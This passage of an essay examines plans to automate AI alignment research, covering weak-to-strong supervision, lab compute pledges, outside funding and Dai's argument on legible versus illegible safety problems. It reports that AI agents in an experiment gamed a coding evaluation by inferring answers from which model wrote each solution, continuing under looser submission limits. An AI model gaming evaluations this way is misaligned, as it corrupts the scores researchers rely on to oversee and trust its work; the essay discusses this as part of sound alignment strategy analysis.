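Carlsmith answers this difficulty by splitting alignment research into two kinds. Empirical research looks like normal science, with experiments that can go wrong, and he thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating that kind of work. Conceptual research has no such check, so people evaluate it mostly by thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak method. He therefore wants to automate empirical research first, then use a huge amount of it to make conceptual research safe to automate.

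The second step works because people can evaluate research by examining either the output or the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can check the equations or find out who wrote it and how. Agents doing empirical work could improve both kinds of evaluation, for example by testing whether debate helps people spot bad arguments and whether a given training method produces models that try to mislead. With good evidence of that kind, people could give some credence to an agent's claim that the list lacks an important problem, even if they couldn't fully judge the claim themselves.

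Wen and colleagues hope for something similar from weak-to-strong supervision. A person grading an agent's work on a fuzzy task is a weak teacher who makes mistakes. If a training method could reliably use a weak teacher's labels to draw out what a strong model knows, imperfect human grades would be enough to train agents on problems that have no score.

Both proposals need people's judgement to be at least roughly right on the tasks that nobody can yet score. In the April experiment, the researchers picked a teacher that beat random guessing. Human reviewers may not be even roughly right about overlooked problems. Suppose reviewers judge 100 proposed research directions, five of which raise an important problem that the field has missed. If they judge the other 95 correctly and reject those five as irrelevant, their labels are 95% accurate. But all the errors are on the missed problems,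 and a model trained on the labels may learn to avoid such ideas.

One good reply is that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must believe that people can recognize a solution when they see one. Carlsmith finds this reply incomplete because people who evaluate a human colleague's work usually have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do good research. They may have less evidence of this about an AI system, so they need to be better at judging the work itself. He also notes that human researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

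Carlsmith lists practical ways automation could fail even without scheming, and these are likely to affect the missing problems most. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. AI systems are also much better at tasks that someone has worked to make them good at, by building tools and fixing problems in training. A research area that nobody has named has the fewest examples, and nobody is building tools for it. Carlsmith says he has no fancy response to these failures, and that people have to put in the work and make the time.

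Time may be the scarcest of these. Leike pointed out to Filan that a large pre-training run usually takes a few months, during which a developer could put its automated researcher to work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is much less hopeful. He wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that his group doesn't think anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for AI companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI.

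Carlsmith doesn't want people to step aside once they have an alignment MVP. He distinguishes having one from a "hand-off", after which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Before a hand-off, agents could work without waiting for approval while people checked the results and stepped in when something was wrong. Those checks catch bad research, but a neglected problem produces no results to check. Someone would have to look for it, and the published experiments give little reason to expect agents to do that unasked, because agents left to themselves clustered on familiar methods.

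### Where does the time that agents save go?

Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so work on well-specified problems takes time away from vaguer, riskier ideas, where human judgement matters most. Agents that take over the well-specified problems would free up that time.

Their own experiment supports part of this, since the agents far outscored the methods the researchers had tuned themselves. But it also created new work for people, who had to protect the score.

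In the coding task, for example, agents had to judge whether solutions to programming problems were correct. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that agents couldn't guess the answer from the difficulty. They also collected solutions from many language models so that one model's style wouldn't reveal the answer. But the agents grouped the solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups tended to be right. Limiting how often agents could submit predictions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways.

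The effort per result may fall, because a team can reuse a good test bed for many runs. But new problems need new test beds, and researchers who spent their freed hours building them would be working on problems that are about to get a score. That work is useful, but it would leave out problems that may never have a score.

Checking agents' work also takes time, and more agents produce more work to check. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported that OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in September. If a person needs an hour to check a day of agent work, a researcher at that ratio would spend about three hours of an eight-hour day checking. At eight agent-workdays per person, checking would fill the day and leave no time for vague, risky bets. The outcome depends on whether checking speeds up as quickly as agents multiply,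 which OpenAI's ratio doesn't measure.

No lab appears to have published figures on what its alignment researchers do with the time agents save them. The closest evidence is about where one lab's managers reassigned staff. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced several voluntary safety measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

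This shows that a lab can shift a lot of skilled people into safety within months if its leaders want to, which is encouraging. It is weaker evidence for the freed-time argument. Amodei presented the moves as part of meeting a higher standard of safety, and Mathur doesn't report that agents had freed these people from any work. They also moved into areas of work that Anthropic had already named. Some may end up on neglected questions within alignment, but someone who joins a monitoring team will mostly work on monitoring.

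Individual researchers also have reasons to keep working where agents are useful. Someone who can oversee ten interpretability experiments a week may find it hard to justify spending a year on a question such as which values an AI system should hold, when the result might be a single essay with uncertain conclusions. Wen and colleagues say they want to work on such questions, and they may well do so. But the argument depends on many researchers doing the same and on their managers allowing it.

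### Work that outside funders support

Other institutions don't have to follow a lab's research plan. The largest relevant fund for which figures are available is the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In February 2026 the UK government announced the fund's first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and said more than £27 million was available. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million and announces a second round of grants for that summer.

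Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Recipients can also get computing power and mentoring from the institute's scientists. The project's expert advisory board includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, according to Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026).

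OpenAI made the best argument for such a fund when it joined. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation’s roadmap". It also wanted to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as AI advances. It said its money would not influence which projects the fund selects.

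The fund's fields include economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity. Some of these match the gaps in the labs' plans fairly well:

| Gap in the labs' plans | What outside programs offer |
|---|---|
| Alignment theory | Alignment Project grants in computational complexity and cryptography |
| Groups of agents | Alignment Project grants in economics and game theory, which study how separate parties behave towards each other |
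| Judging work that has no score | Possibly the grants in cognitive science |
| Moral status of AI systems | An area of Anthropic's fellows program |
| Choosing values; gradual loss of human influence; concentration of power | No clear match in the fund's listed fields |

The matches in the table are guesses based on the names of the fields, since a grant in economics could cover many things. The last row follows partly from how the fund defines its subject. The government describes alignment as making AI systems reliably act as people intend, which is the thin sense of the word, so reviewers may think that questions about what people should intend, or who should decide, belong elsewhere.

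The fund is also small compared with the amount of work agents can do. Business Today puts its £27 million total at about $34 million. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues estimated for their agents, that would pay for the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform for about 12 days, before the cost of any experiments. Most of those agents don't work on alignment. Individual projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and a grant to a good theorist may be worth more than a great many agent-hours. But outside funders can't keep the neglected areas at a constant share of the field when agents multiply the work in the others.

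Outside funding brings different people into the decision. A committee that includes cryptographers may notice an omission that a team of machine learning researchers would miss. Anthropic's fellows program adds less of this variety because the company's own mentors propose the projects.

### What happened to OpenAI's 20%?

A developer could also protect neglected research by reserving resources for it before anyone knows what it will produce. OpenAI tried something like this in July 2023, when it committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to Superalignment over four years.

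Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024) anonymously that OpenAI never delivered the 20% of its computing power it had promised. The team received far less, through an ordinary budget that the company revised every quarter. Senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budget meetings. Kahn published these accounts in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* a week after the team's leaders left. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment.

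Leike similarly wrote in public after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In 2026 Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days, but another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

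One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a token amount at first with most of it in the final year. If it meant 5% a year, OpenAI could have kept it while giving the team a shrinking share of its computing power. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and gave the team 5 units a year for four years. If the company's annual supply was 100 units in the first year and doubled every year after that, the team's share would fall from 5% to about 0.6% by the fourth. Kahn's sources agreed that the team didn't get close to 20% of the original amount on any reading.

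In Kahn's account, a source said that a shortage of computing power blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team still published its weak-to-strong paper. The shortage therefore stopped riskier work but not experiments that needed little computing power and had a clear score. Several sources thought that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence inside the company to win arguments over computing power. A problem with no team also has no one with that influence to argue for it.

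After Leike's criticism, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that, by Kahn's account, put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Altman restated the pledge in August 2024. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, he wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company".

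That wording covers much more than the original pledge, which was for research on aligning superintelligence. Two years later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported how much compute OpenAI's new monitoring used. Monitoring may be an excellent use of the money, but it covers models that OpenAI already runs. Under the 2024 wording, a company could spend heavily on monitoring, count it towards its pledge, and have nothing left for a problem outside its plans.

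### Commitments in 2026

No developer appears to have repeated the kind of promise made in 2023, to reserve a fixed share of computing power for long-term alignment research. Anthropic's measures of November 2026 come closest, though they reserve people and time instead. Besides moving staff, the company delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. It will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that safety and security researchers may use the model during that time, once Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use.

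Capabilities research usually gets the benefit of a new model at least as soon as alignment research does, and a head start of this kind reverses that. But its value depends on the kind of work. In 14 days, a team of five agents like those in Chen and colleagues' August study, which had up to 48 hours for each failure, could finish seven runs in a row, and a lab could run many teams at once, while a person thinking about what the plan has left out gets ten working days. Amodei says the wait is meant to let human researchers study the new model's properties. He also wants legislators to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days before companies use a much more capable model to improve its successor.

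Companies can withdraw voluntary measures. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe, although it said it would keep the original commitments if it had a substantial lead over its rivals. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*) that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments might lead to a treaty or legislation, but this had not happened. Competition also puts pressure on companies to drop research that is slow to produce results.

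An outside check could at least show whether a company keeps a promise about resources. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Its example is an imaginary company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 4% for other research, a category that includes safety. Figures like these, with agreed definitions, would have made it much harder to dispute what OpenAI owed the Superalignment team. They still wouldn't show how a lab divides its safety research, so a particular problem could get no computing power even if the total for safety rose.

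### Could solving the visible problems make things worse?

The routes described so far assume that progress on the listed problems does no harm to the unlisted ones. Dai (2025) disputes this in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He writes that he felt bad about the news that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, despite having often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, and that this reaction prompted the argument.

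Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. They are unlikely to release a powerful system, or allow its release, while a legible problem looks unsolved. They may well release it with an illegible problem unsolved, because they don't know about it. Solving legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that, for reducing existential risk, work on highly legible problems has little value and may do net harm.

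He thinks the best thing to do with an illegible problem is to make it legible, which he considers almost as good as solving it. Solving it while it is still illegible may accomplish little, since developers are unlikely to use the solution. Researchers and funders also tend to neglect illegible problems, for the same reasons leaders do.

Automated researchers would strengthen this effect if they sped up the legible work most. In the made-up example below, the visible problems need ten more years of work at the present pace and a hidden problem needs eight, with different people working on each. Decision-makers release the system as soon as every problem they can see is solved.

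| Case | Release | Hidden problem solved | Hidden work done at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | Year 10 | Year 8 | All |
| Agents make visible work five times as fast | Year 2 | Year 8 | 25% |
| Agents make all the work five times as fast | Year 2 | Year 1.6 | All |
| Agents speed up only visible work, but decision-makers learn of the hidden problem | Year 8 | Year 8 | All |

In the second case, the hidden problem gets no less attention than before, but it is still unsolved at release. A problem can be legible without having a score, however. The overall safety assessment has no score for agents to optimize, but any executive can understand why it matters. This argument applies most strongly to problems that are both obscure and unscored, such as Dai's questions about what makes philosophical reasoning correct.

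Commenters on the post most often objected to the assumption that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Dai replied that the conclusion would still follow if readers replaced "legible safety problems" with problems that are actually likely to hold up a release.

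That reply keeps the argument valid but narrows its scope, because if only a few problems ever delay a release, only work on those few can bring it forward. Another commenter used this point to defend Carlsmith's move. They thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor model specification, so improving the specification would make the outcome better without making it arrive sooner.

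Events since then make the original assumption more plausible, at least for short delays. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026. Anthropic's delay to January fits the assumption even better, because Mynavi News reports that the company will wait longer if its safety and security improvements are not good enough by then. Its schedule therefore depends on problems it already recognizes, which is roughly the situation Dai describes. Neither delay is long, and neither company has shown that it would accept one of several years.

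The other main objection is that legible and illegible problems are connected. Dai attributes a version of this to Paul Christiano. Solving an obscure problem, such as aligning systems far more capable than people, may first require solving a more obvious one, such as aligning today's models. Work on the obvious problem then builds the knowledge needed for the obscure one. Dai would ask how strong this dependence is, and whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. Carlsmith's plan has the same structure as Christiano's argument, since it uses empirical research to make conceptual research possible.

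Legibility also comes in degrees, as another commenter noted, and trying to solve a half-understood problem can help others see it. The weak-to-strong paper did something like this by turning a vague worry about supervising smarter systems into an experiment. Dai agrees that problems can become legible, but he thinks that when one does, its researchers should consider moving to one that is still illegible instead of carrying on out of habit.

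Some commenters thought that most of the philosophical problems could wait. They argued that if developers build an AI system that accepts correction, people can work out the hard questions afterwards, with its help. This applies the bootstrapping argument to questions of value. Dai worries that people's moral views are themselves unreliable, and a commenter who favoured waiting admitted that someone would still have to decide when and how to correct the system. Neglected problems may also be neglected for good reasons, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work.

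Dai had left examples out of the post because he expected readers to dismiss any problem that was truly illegible to them. After many requests, he published a list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). It includes the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the concentration of power that could follow if advanced AI makes very large organizations more efficient. One commenter on the list expected alignment work at AI labs to address legible problems "almost by definition", except for the work of people who try to make other problems legible to their colleagues. Dai hopes that Carlsmith will spend part of his time at Anthropic doing this.

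Dai's list was so long that he came close to despairing that people could make all its problems clear to the right decision-makers. He saw future AI advisers as one possible source of hope, since they might understand the problems even if today's leaders don't. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy. AI-assisted safety research also requires AIs that are good at philosophy, and Dai lists this requirement among the problems he has tried to get others to see, without much success so far.
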